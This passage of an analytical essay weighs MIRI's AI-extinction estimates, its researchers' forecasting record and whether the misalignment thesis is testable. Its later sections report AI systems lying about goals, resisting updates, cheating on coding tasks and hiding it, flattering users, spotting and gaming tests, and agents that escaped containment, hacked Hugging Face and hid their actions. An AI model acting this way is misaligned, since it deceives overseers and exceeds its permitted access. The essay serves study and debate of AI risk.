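Bensinger published the answers to rebut a rumour that everyone on MIRI's research team gave humanity less than a 5 percent chance. He cautioned that the five respondents might not be typical of the institute, but at least three people there were much less pessimistic than its leaders. MIRI's near-certainty is therefore best understood as the view of Yudkowsky, Soares and some of their colleagues.

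### Do the figures agree?

| Who and when | Event | Condition | Time span | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five MIRI researchers, 2021 | AI that doesn't do what its deployers intend costs the future most of its value | None | Open | 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98% | Bensinger's comment |
| Soares, 2022 | Ruin from misaligned AGI | None | "Our lifetimes" | Above 90% | So8res |
| MIRI's research leadership, 2025 | Extinction | No aggressive policy response soon | Open | "Upward of 90%" | *The Problem* |
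| Soares, 2025 | Extinction | Current trends continue | Open | At least 95% | *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* |
| Harms, 2025 | Doom | Humanity stays on its current path | Open | 80 to 95% | Shapira |
| Soares, 2026 | Extinction | None | Ten years | Above 50% | Gioino |
| Yudkowsky, undated | AI kills Kevin Roose | None stated | Roose's lifetime | 99.5%, as Roose recalls it | DT Next |
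| Gillen, formerly of MIRI, 2025 | Doom | Humanity stays on its current path | Open | 90 to 99% | Shapira |
| Hubinger, formerly of MIRI, 2026 | Extinction | None | Ten years | Above 10% | Axios |

The table leaves out the 69 and 77 percent that Soares got by multiplying Carlsmith's stages, because he considered both too low.

Soares's figures are consistent only if he also believes some things he hasn't put numbers on. In 2022 he put the overall risk above 90 percent. If the risk on the current path is 95 percent, and humanity would be safe if it left that path, then the chance that humanity changes course has to be below about 5 percent. If the risk on the current path is 99 percent, that chance can be as high as 9 percent. Either way, he can't have had much hope in 2022 that governments would stop the race, which matches the mood of his post. MIRI still moved into policy work the following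 year, which makes sense because even a 5 percent chance of saving everyone is worth working for.

Suppose Soares still puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes at 90 percent, and puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at exactly 50 percent. Then even if humanity survived to 2036, he would think ruin had probably only been delayed, with an 80 percent chance of it happening later.

People at MIRI agree fairly well about the current path. Harms's range goes up to 95 percent, Gillen's includes 95, and Soares's starts there. Their estimates are further apart when expressed as odds. Harms's lower end, 80 percent, is 4 to 1, while the figure Roose remembers for Yudkowsky is 199 to 1. If both figures are for the current path, evidence that brought Harms from 80 percent down to even odds would leave Yudkowsky at about 50 to 1, or 98 percent.

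Hubinger's estimate of "above 10 percent" is for the same event and time period as Soares's latest figure. Both are lower bounds, so they don't conflict, though someone who privately thought the probability was 60 percent would be unlikely to say "above 10".

### The Olympiad forecast

None of those forecasts can be checked yet. Yudkowsky's best-known numerical forecast that can be checked is about mathematics. In late 2021, he and Paul Christiano were debating whether AI progress would be sudden or smooth, and they struggled to find near-term events to which they would assign different odds. One was whether, by 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win a gold medal. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16 percent, and Christiano put it below 8 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard.

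Longterm Wiki, which lists Yudkowsky's forecasts, scores this one as correct. That is generous, because "above 16 percent" isn't a prediction that something will happen. If he meant about 16 percent, he thought it probably wouldn't happen, as Christiano did. On the Brier score, where lower is better, that forecast would get 0.71 and Christiano's 8 percent would get 0.85.

How much credit Yudkowsky deserves depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. He gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours his picture of AI progress by two to one. A reader who had given that picture a 25 percent chance of being the better one would now give it 40 percent, as the odds move from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3. Christiano had said in advance that a win would count as this much evidence, which is one bit.

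The true ratio could be higher, since Yudkowsky's figure was a minimum and Christiano's a maximum. It would be ten to one if Yudkowsky privately thought 40 percent and Christiano 4, but neither committed to those numbers. Yudkowsky's 16 percent for what happened was about seven times the superforecasters' 2.3 percent. He deserves some credit for judging how fast AI would improve at mathematics better than people with excellent general forecasting records.

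This win is much weaker evidence for the extinction claim. A gold medal shows that AI improved quickly, which has little to do with what a superintelligence would want. Eight wins of this size in a row would multiply the odds by 256, more than the factor of 171 needed to go from 10 to 95 percent, but they would only raise confidence in Yudkowsky's views on the speed of progress.

Longterm Wiki also records a disagreement on which Christiano seems to have been closer to right than Yudkowsky so far. Yudkowsky expected AI systems to improve themselves extremely fast before they could make superhuman contributions in other fields. Christiano expected self-improvement to look like AI systems doing research much as people do. By the autumn of 2026, AI was solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, apparently without the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky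 thought would come first. The wiki lists his forecast of a sudden takeoff as pending, and it may still come true, but he seems to have been wrong about the order. Neither man gave a probability for this, so nobody can score their forecasts in bits.

### Garfinkel's critique

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made the best-known case against Yudkowsky's record in 2022, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Some people had become more pessimistic because Yudkowsky was so pessimistic, and Garfinkel thought they should give Yudkowsky's opinion less weight. He collected Yudkowsky's old forecasts to show why.

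Garfinkel's clearest examples are very old. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his small team might build an AI that surpassed human intelligence, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticises Yudkowsky's position in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which was that a single project might leap far ahead of everyone else without much computing power. AI has since advanced more gradually and with enormous amounts of computing power, though Garfinkel admits that people can dispute how to score the debate.

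Reviewers often quote the nanotechnology forecast. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) lists it alongside the Y2K bug and Malthus's prediction of mass starvation, but adds that "you can be overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

Yudkowsky has long asked readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person, which would exclude both of Garfinkel's clearest examples. The request is reasonable as far as the content of his beliefs goes, since few people would want to answer for their opinions at 20. He also dropped his plan to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible once he saw the alignment problem, years before events could have forced him to. But his old forecast, like the extinction claim, was that a powerful technology would arrive and, by default, kill everyone. He held that view confidently and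 it was wrong. Someone deciding how far to trust his confidence today should count that against him a little, though less than a mistake from his forties.

In a comment under the post, Garfinkel explained that he had read a lot of old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions a few years earlier and had come away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. He acknowledged that he had left this out of the post, and that readers need to know it to judge how representative his examples are.

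A list of a forecaster's misses shows overconfidence only if one also knows how many predictions the forecaster made and how confident they were in each. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes 50 predictions with 90 percent confidence will get about five wrong, and anyone who reads everything the forecaster wrote can find those five. Nobody knows how many predictions Yudkowsky has made or how confident he was in each. His admirers have the same problem when they list his successes, such as worrying about AI decades before most researchers did.

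### Did MIRI expect AI to misunderstand people?

When a forecast has no numbers to check, people can disagree for years about what it predicted. The longest such argument is about human values. In an old essay, Yudkowsky imagined an "outcome pump", a device that brings about whatever its user asks for. When someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, it blows up the building and throws her out. Many readers took this to mean that a powerful AI would misunderstand what people want. Chatbots now understand such requests well, so MIRI appeared to have been wrong.

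Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a more careful version of this argument in 2023. He accepted that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, but said MIRI had also thought it would be very hard to write down human values in a form a machine could use. GPT-4 could already judge most everyday outcomes about as well as a sensible person. If developers can get a usable description of human values by asking a language model, he argued, one part of alignment has turned out easier than MIRI thought, and its researchers should have become somewhat less pessimistic.

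Yudkowsky replied that, if asked at the time, he would have said a superintelligence would be good at predicting what humans write. He worried that it could predict what people want without wanting it too. Bensinger agreed with him, and said that the outcome pump is bad at understanding language but that the argument doesn't depend on this, because a pump that could hold a conversation would still need the right goals. He also pointed out that MIRI had taken care to say in its first technical research agenda, in 2014, that poor language skills weren't the problem.

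Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at general science, and that this had changed some of their thinking about AI.

MIRI seems to be right on the narrow question. The 2014 agenda is good evidence because MIRI wrote it long before it had any need to defend itself. Barnett's point still holds, though. Suppose a person in 2014 thought success required both a usable description of human values and a way to make an AI care about it, and gave the first a 30 percent chance and the second a 10 percent chance, for a 3 percent chance of success overall. If language models raise the first figure to 90 percent, the chance of success triples to 9 percent. The person would still be 91 percent sure of failure, but would have updated by more than one bit, which is a larger update than the Olympiad warranted.

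Yudkowsky wrote in the same exchange that he wished all the old conversations were in one searchable archive so that he could show people what he had said. Dated probabilities would have been a better record of what he expected. If he had written in 2010 that AI had a 10 percent chance of passing for a sensible adult in conversation by 2023, nobody would need to infer his forecast from a story about a burning building.

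### Warning shots

Soares also made a forecast without a probability, and events have begun to test it. In 2022 he thought it was wishful thinking to expect an AI "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, to make people act sensibly. He cited the response to COVID and a mistake of his own. After the 2012 American election he saw pressure building among voters and hoped it would push both parties in directions he liked. He was right about the pressure, but the 2016 election wasn't what he had hoped for. He concluded that a shock to the world tends to leave it in some stranger state.

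In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many tried to hide what they had done. Soares told Thompson that he found the incident encouraging because people could watch parts of his argument play out and it apparently did no permanent damage. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic a few weeks later brought the subject to a much larger audience. Gioino reports that Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and that Soares suggested he consider organising his coworkers instead. Soares said he was "super glad" that Coxon ignored this advice.

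Soares's 2022 forecast is hard to judge right or wrong because he never said what response would count as people waking up or how unlikely he thought it was. More people are paying attention, but no government has shut down frontier AI development, which Soares thinks governments should do.

### What the record can show about calibration

A few forecasts can't show whether someone is well calibrated, even when they come with numbers. Suppose a forecaster always says "95 percent" and is right 95 percent of the time, but an observer suspects that the true rate is only 80 percent. Each success shifts the observer's odds by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, in the forecaster's favour, and each failure shifts them by a factor of 4 against. On average, it takes about 32 forecasts before the evidence favours the forecaster by 20 to 1. It takes about 120 to distinguish a 99 percent forecaster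 from a 95 percent one to the same standard.

MIRI's researchers have publicly made far fewer than 32 resolved forecasts with stated probabilities. The one famous example is the Olympiad forecast, for which Yudkowsky gave only a minimum probability. The nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 forecast about his own team are good evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident as a young man, but the record since then doesn't support a firm verdict. People who say his track record discredits him or has earned their trust are claiming more than they can know.

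Soares's latest estimate will be easier to score than most, but it won't settle much either. If humanity is still here in October 2036, a forecaster who gave extinction a 50 percent chance will have assigned that outcome about half the probability assigned by someone who gave extinction almost no chance. That two-to-one ratio is one bit of evidence, as much as Yudkowsky gained from the Olympiad, and Soares could reply that he never expected the date to be easy to predict.

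He and Yudkowsky could build a better record with fairly little effort by publishing a few dozen forecasts, each with a probability, about what AI systems and the companies that build them will do in the next year or two. Outsiders would then learn how often people at MIRI are right when they say they are 95 percent sure, though being right about these forecasts wouldn't prove that they are right about extinction.

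## Whether the claim can be tested before superintelligence exists

A good forecasting record would be evidence about the people at MIRI. Their critics also want evidence about the theory, so they ask what it implies about AI systems that people can already examine.

### The charge

In a 2024 comment on MIRI's communications strategy, Matthew Barnett put the chance of AI doom this century, assuming no global pause, below 20 percent, and he thought several people at MIRI put it above 80 percent. He argued that anyone whose model supports such sweeping claims with high confidence should be able to use it to make new predictions about the years before the disaster. Other people could then check those predictions and judge the model. As far as he knew, MIRI had made no major prediction of this kind in 20 years that events had confirmed.

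In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued at length that MIRI's claim about misalignment can't be tested before superintelligence exists. They weren't neutral, because they had co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics told them that their work would destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory of training supported by evidence from existing AIs, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory with testable implications only for ASI "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way. By their account, whenever the evidence seemed to go against Yudkowsky and Soares, the two replied that their theory had always allowed for it. Barnett and colleagues don't claim to know whether Yudkowsky and Soares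 reinterpreted their old claims or had always been too vague to be wrong.

Barnett and colleagues think MIRI's theory would most naturally predict that AIs plot to kill everyone. Their main evidence against it is that millions of people talk to AIs every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and hardly ever catch one plotting this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly talk is weak evidence, because developers train an AI repeatedly until it talks that way, and many different goals could produce the same talk. Barnett and colleagues reply that this objection would apply to people too. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be poisoning everyone, but people eat the cookies unless they have specific evidence of a plot.

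The cookie analogy is weaker than it looks because people trust the coworker based on what they know about human beings, very few of whom poison their colleagues. They don't have that kind of knowledge about AIs. Developers also spend months adjusting an AI until it behaves the way they want, which nobody has done to the coworker. But Barnett and colleagues are right that the possibility of a bad motive isn't evidence of one.

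### What "unfalsifiable" could mean

The extinction claim is testable in principle because a possible observation would count against it. If a company builds ASI with roughly present methods and people are still alive fifty years later, the claim is wrong. MIRI could defend the claim by saying that the methods had changed too much or that fifty years wasn't long enough. It could easily clarify the wording by stating now what would count as a present method and how long people would have to survive.

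A more serious problem is that the decisive observation comes only after somebody builds ASI, and if MIRI is right, nobody survives to use it. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone and engineers can test their ideas on it, and "after", when it could kill everyone if it tried, so the ideas have to work the first time.

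Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend some time at similar intermediate levels of power, where people can watch for problems and correct them. They think this has worked so far, since language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI found faults and patched them. A commenter on LessWrong replied that none of this removes the critical try, because sooner or later some AI will have the option of killing everyone, and no earlier AI will have had it. Gradual progress would let people test systems closer and closer to the dangerous one, which would make the last step smaller, though still untested.

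A theory can also fit every observation so far, which is a problem only if none of those observations could have contradicted it. One LessWrong commenter extracted a list of predictions from MIRI's first blog post, published in 2007, including that an AI can earn money and that an AI can be charismatic. The predictions have held up, but MIRI risked little by making them, since an uncharismatic AI in 2025 wouldn't have refuted the claim that an AI *can* be charismatic.

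The extinction claim could be true even if nobody can test it. Another LessWrong commenter thought people should be suspicious when someone is highly confident in a claim that nobody can test in practice, which fairly describes MIRI's position.

### Predicting the end without the middle

Yudkowsky replies that endpoints can be easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a "cop-out" that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting. Several people then gave him examples where the endpoint is easier to predict.

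No human can predict the moves of the chess engine Stockfish 16, but anyone who plays against it can predict the result. Chemists can often predict a reaction's final products, although they can barely observe the unstable substances that form along the way. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

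These examples show that Yudkowsky's principle is sound. Barnett replied that people have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect a chemical reaction to settle, and that he had seen no comparable reasons for AGI. Theories like these also usually predict the intermediate stages. If a physicist starts with 1,000 of those atoms, about 500 should be left after one minute, 250 after two and 31 after five. If 900 were left after five minutes, the physicist would stop trusting the prediction for the hour.

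The same is true of chess. Under the standard rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. That is 0.76 for a lead of 200 points, 0.91 for 400 and 0.99 for 800. Players have tested this curve, at least roughly, in an enormous number of games at many different gaps in strength. Nobody has a curve for how the chance that an AI kills everyone rises with its lead over humans.

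Another commenter argued that MIRI should be able to predict, for the years before ASI, the things its theory is about, though it doesn't have to predict everything, such as which company will be ahead. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it next month, but not its colour. People who forecast the climate of 2100 also have forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would look suspicious if they didn't.

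One of MIRI's defenders answered that Leonardo da Vinci guessed people would fly, because birds do, centuries before anyone could have described an aeroplane. Barnett accepted this kind of argument for the claims that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he didn't see how it could justify a probability above 80 percent. It's hard to disagree with him, since no one could have learned from birds how the first passengers would fare.

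Barnett also thought the chess example contained too many hidden assumptions: that humans and AIs are in a contest only one side can win, that all the humans are on one side and all the AIs on the other, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means killing everyone rather than, say, ending up richer. Stockfish's record is good evidence about who wins once a contest has begun, but MIRI has to show from the AI's goals that there would be a contest.

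MIRI's supporters have a better explanation for the lack of early signs. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* point by point, notes that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so one that destroyed humanity today would gain nothing. On this view, AIs that can't win have little reason to plot, and Barnett and colleagues attribute to MIRI's theory a prediction that doesn't follow from it. This reading seems right, but it also means that MIRI can't count the absence of plots so far as evidence for its theory, because every theory in the dispute predicted that none would appear yet.

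### Whether optimism is any easier to test

If the claim that ASI will kill everyone can't be tested in advance, neither can the claim that it will leave us alive. An exasperated LessWrong commenter summarised the debate as one in which everyone first tells MIRI that AGI isn't coming, then admits that it is coming but says it won't kill anyone, and then adds that MIRI's view is unfalsifiable and so not worth believing. In one respect, the extinction claim is easier to refute, because people who had lived alongside an ASI for a century would know that MIRI was wrong, while extinction would leave nobody to see that the optimists were wrong.

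Barnett answered that the two claims don't start out equally probable. Like Scott Alexander, he starts from a low probability of doom because most technologies haven't destroyed the world. That reasoning holds only if ASI is comparable to other technologies.

Another answer doesn't depend on this. If no evidence available before ASI could separate the two views, people should keep the probability that their other reasons support. Those reasons have to be much stronger to support 95 percent than 30 percent. The same applies at the other extreme. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues put the chance that a single being dominates all others within ten years below 0.001 percent, and called this upper bound "just a guess". The commenter would need much stronger evidence for odds of 100,000 to 1 than MIRI would for 19 to 1.

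Optimists have also made testable predictions, and some have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said that companies would never connect AIs to the internet and let them do whatever they want. By 2025 companies were selling AI agents, and someone had given a chatbot its own Twitter account. But LeCun's mistake was about what companies would do, so it gives little information about what an AI would want.

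### Six lines of evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that today's AIs support their theory. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, also in the supplement, they compare an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose strange drives happen to line up with helpfulness. Both would act helpfully in ordinary use, so people have to look at edge cases to tell them apart. Yudkowsky and Soares list six, which they say look just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, in contrast to the theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice".

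Barnett and colleagues think all six behaviours are distinctly human and that a "human drives" theory explains them better. There are therefore three competing theories, and it is useful to ask which of them would have led people to expect each behaviour beforehand.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, hid its abilities, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. Nobody who thought it was easy to make AIs nice would have predicted this, although the worst of it happened under instructions that invited scheming. Anthropic reported that the final version behaved roughly like other models. MIRI can fairly claim to have expected such behaviour, because it had argued for years that an AI with almost any goal will resist interference. A theory that AIs have human-like drives also predicts it, since threatened people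 lie and blackmail too.

In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models showed a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update. Yudkowsky and Soares add the words "or at least acted out", which matters because a model trained on thousands of stories about murderous computers might be continuing the story it seems to be in. Someone who believed that language models only play roles could have predicted the result without assuming they have any drives.

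Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks. According to one user, it apologised when caught, then cheated again where it was harder to spot. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues showed that researchers knew about this kind of problem before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a target and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. In a 2004 paper, a Lego robot meant to follow a track drove back and forth along one straight stretch. Anyone who knew this literature would have expected AIs to cheat, whether or not they thought AIs would have alien minds.

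xAI's Grok praised Nazism and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that Hitler was a real person. S.K. points out that the instruction thought to have set Grok off only told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, and that hardly any human would react to this by playing MechaHitler. The content was human and the reaction wasn't. None of the three theories would have led anyone to expect it in particular, though it's most embarrassing for the view that niceness is easy.

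After an update, ChatGPT flattered its users excessively. People like flattery, so an AI that learns from their approval will learn to flatter. MIRI can cite this as a case where OpenAI didn't get what it wanted, but Barnett and colleagues, who think "you do get what you train for", can reply that OpenAI got exactly what it rewarded.

The last case is chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that a chatbot will answer, when asked, that encouraging a delusion is harmful, and then do it anyway. This is a good example of the distinction they drew, years before ChatGPT existed, between knowing what people want and wanting it too. But many humans also do things they know are harmful.

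The six cases are strong evidence against the theory that niceness is easy, but poor evidence that AIs have alien drives rather than human ones. The supplement has better examples of strangeness elsewhere on the same page, such as conversations between AIs that drift into gibberish, and a model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. S.K. adds a fascination with spirals that appeared in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which nobody can easily explain. A theory based on human drives would find these behaviors hard to account for.

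Some readers thought the dispute was irrelevant. One wrote that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster, and S.K. remarked that if AIs have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than keeping Germans from endorsing Nazism. They are right that the dispute doesn't affect whether people should worry, but it matters more for near-certainty, because human drives usually include some concern for other people. If AIs inherited even a little of that concern, the claim that *everyone* dies would be harder to defend.

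In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, because there are many reasons for acting nicely today that wouldn't lead to a good outcome later. They are right that how often an AI acts nicely doesn't establish its character, but their argument doesn't show how many of the AIs that act nicely do so for such reasons.

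### How much friendly behaviour should count

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joseph Carlsmith says that people who worry about alignment often want to "have the evidence both ways". He says they treat an AI's bad behaviour in an unfamiliar situation as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in such situations as a sign that it's easy. He accepts that people can count neither as evidence and use the bad cases only to illustrate a view they hold for other reasons. But if they learn from the bad cases, he thinks they should also learn from the good ones.

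A small calculation shows why he's right, and also why the good cases may not count for much. Suppose friendly behaviour in today's models has a probability of 0.90 if MIRI's theory is true and 0.95 if its rival is. Someone who starts at even odds and then observes friendly behaviour should give MIRI's theory a probability of

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 0.49.

The observation has moved them by about one point, so Yudkowsky and Soares are entitled to call it weak evidence.

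The same two figures also fix what misbehaviour is worth. Its probability is 0.10 under MIRI's theory and 0.05 under the rival, so it would take the same person from 50 percent to 67. That is a rise of 17 points for bad behaviour against a fall of one for good behaviour, which can look like cheating. It isn't, because on these figures the observer expects to see good behaviour 92.5 percent of the time. Weighting the two results by how often they would happen gives

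0.925 × 0.486 + 0.075 × 0.667 = 0.50,

which is where the observer started. Before looking, nobody can expect that the evidence will on average support their own side. If misbehaviour would raise their confidence, its absence has to lower it.

If friendly behaviour has the same probability under both theories, say 0.95, then observing it doesn't cause even the one-point fall. But misbehaviour then has a probability of 0.05 under both, so it isn't evidence for either theory, and the six lines of evidence are only illustrations. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this position when they warn, on the same page as their list, that lessons from language models may not carry over to ASI, which might rewrite itself or come from a new breakthrough. They could hold that view consistently, but they couldn't also say that the list supports their theory.

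Small amounts of evidence add up, which is why Barnett and colleagues mention the millions of people who use AIs. Twenty independent observations of the kind above would lower the probability of MIRI's theory from 50 percent to 25 percent, and a hundred would lower it to below half a percent. But conversations with a chatbot aren't independent, because they all come from one model with one training history. After the first few, each new conversation adds almost no evidence. A new model from a different company, or an entirely new kind of situation, adds more.

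Edge cases could provide even more evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that people should look there. Suppose the probability that a model behaves well under strange and stressful conditions is 0.50 if MIRI is right and 0.80 if the rival theory is right. An observer who starts out 50 percent confident in MIRI's view would then rise to 71 percent after seeing bad behaviour and fall to 38 percent after seeing good behaviour. If the theories differ on edge cases, Yudkowsky and Soares should be noticeably less worried when a model handles them well.

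They have been reluctant to accept this when a result seems to go against them. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, in the supplement, discusses a finding that some people take as evidence that an AI's virtues occur together. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the machinery that chooses which "mask" the AI wears is what matters, not any one mask. They may be right, but this reply lets them dismiss almost any good behaviour as another mask, and if they do that, they should dismiss MechaHitler for the same reason.

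### The incidents of 2026

Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no specific evidence of AIs hiding hostile motives. The following summer, in several separate tests, AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and entered other organisations' computers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate one such attack over several days.

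People who already agreed with MIRI felt vindicated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the events "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), and thought LessWrong readers would have dismissed them as too obvious if posted as fiction. In an anniversary post about the book that September, Yudkowsky and colleagues described swarms of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, looked into their own mortality, and sacrificed themselves for the group. The newsletter Against Moloch noted that Soares had explained in The New York Times why the attack was a big deal.

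The agents' skill was no surprise. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, says that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already implied that leading models could carry out such an attack. Since anyone could have known this, whatever their theory of AI motives, only the agents' willingness to attack can favour one theory over another.

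The clearest advance prediction about willingness came from outside MIRI, in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project. It predicted that companies would train later models to complete long tasks, and that this training would instil a drive to succeed at them by whatever means worked. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that many people had thought language models made the old fears obsolete, because a system that imitates a nice assistant has no goals of its own. AI 2027 answered that this was temporary. Alexander calls the attack "textbook-perfect" for that theory, but he also lists mitigating facts, including that the test was already about hacking, that OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and that it may have set up the test environment badly.

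An excessive drive to finish the task is a form of misalignment, but not an especially alien one. Carlsmith had already written in his essay that AIs seeking power had mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as completing the task. He hadn't yet seen a worrying case of an AI going rogue for the sake of strange long-term goals, though he added that this could change fast. The agents' self-sacrifice is odder. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found it one of the two scariest details, along with the way the agents communicated. In Clark (2026), *Import AI 471*, he wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines had gone up "a lot".

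Clark responded as people should to something they hadn't expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander paraphrases Yudkowsky's usual response to such news as saying that he has imagined this future so often that none of it can affect him. Alexander found it hard to understand people who changed their minds over something so predictable.

But if Yudkowsky's theory predicted such an incident, the absence of one should have counted against it. Suppose his theory gave a 90 percent chance of some such incident by the end of 2026, and a rival theory gave 50 percent. The incident then multiplies the odds on his theory by 1.8. A reader who gave the theory a 10 percent chance should go up to 17 percent, while someone at 99 percent should only go up to 99.4, so Soares could reasonably tell readers to worry more even if he and Yudkowsky hardly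 changed their own minds. If there had been no incident, the odds would have fallen by a factor of five, and the person at 99 percent should have dropped to 95. Nobody at MIRI seems to have said in 2025 that a period without incidents would make them more hopeful, and without a statement like that it's hard to know how much credit they should get when an incident happens.

Alexander criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for the opposite reaction, which in Alexander's telling was to take the limited damage as a sign that rogue AI isn't so bad. He compared this to noticing light rain at the edge of a hurricane and concluding that hurricanes are mild. He is right that the first example of a danger needn't be typical. Still, the attack was roughly what Barnett and colleagues described when they said that AIs would pass through an intermediate stage in which people could see problems and correct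 them. People did see this one, and OpenAI's chief executive said the company had paused training afterwards. MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to bide its time, and an AI doing that wouldn't have revealed itself over an exam. Alexander expects a real superintelligence to make sure there are no useful warnings.

So the incidents are further evidence that it is not easy to make AIs nice. They are much weaker evidence about whether people will get enough warnings before a fatal incident, and near-certainty depends heavily on that.

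AI models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, a less dramatic development that may matter more for testing. S.K. gives this as a reason why nobody can check alignment by watching how models behave. Suppose an aligned model behaves well in 95 percent of tests, while a misaligned one behaves well in every test it recognises and in 40 percent of those it doesn't. If the misaligned model never recognises a test, one good result lowers an observer's probability of misalignment from 50 to 30 percent. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it behaves well 94 percent of the time, and the same result lowers the observer's probability only to 49.7 percent. A good result then provides almost no evidence about alignment, whether or not the model is misaligned.

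MIRI researchers had long expected this difficulty, so they can't be accused of inventing it to protect their theory. But as models improve, their behaviour will provide less and less evidence about the theory unless researchers can look inside them. Alexander describes a case in which an Anthropic model came across the answers to a test it was taking. Researchers happened to be trying out a tool for reading its internal states, and they found reasoning about how to cover its tracks. The model had no information suggesting that anyone could see this. If such tools become reliable, researchers could directly test claims about an AI's hidden motives, including the claim that a model's friendliness is only a mask.

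### What would change their minds

People on both sides have given some idea of the evidence they would respond to, though only some of them in so many words:

- Barnett asked in 2024 for new predictions, derived from MIRI's model, that come true before any disaster.
- Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu call the idea that AIs hide murderous plans implausible because there is no specific evidence for it. Catching AIs at such plans would supply it.
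- Carlsmith would take an AI that goes rogue for strange, long-term goals as a full example of the danger MIRI describes. He takes some comfort whenever good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.
- Yudkowsky and Soares say that edge cases distinguish a kind AI from one with alien drives. They point out that no company has managed to stop people from "jailbreaking" its models, meaning getting them to break their rules with odd inputs, and that nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue one chosen concept. By their own reasoning, success at either should reassure them somewhat.

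MIRI's entry is the vaguest. Its researchers have described what worries them in much more detail than what would make them worry less, and they haven't said how much a given success would lower their confidence.

A year after co-writing *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Ege Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the risk with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on more than he had expected. Erdil put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They still disagreed about how well much more powerful AIs would treat people, and about how relevant it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

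Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions will show which of them is better at judging the pace of progress, but they have little to do with niceness. It would be more useful to predict whether more capable AIs behave worse in difficult situations that they don't recognise as tests. MIRI's theory suggests that they will, and Erdil's side could predict that they won't. Both sides could write down their probabilities, and researchers could then measure the trend across generations of models.
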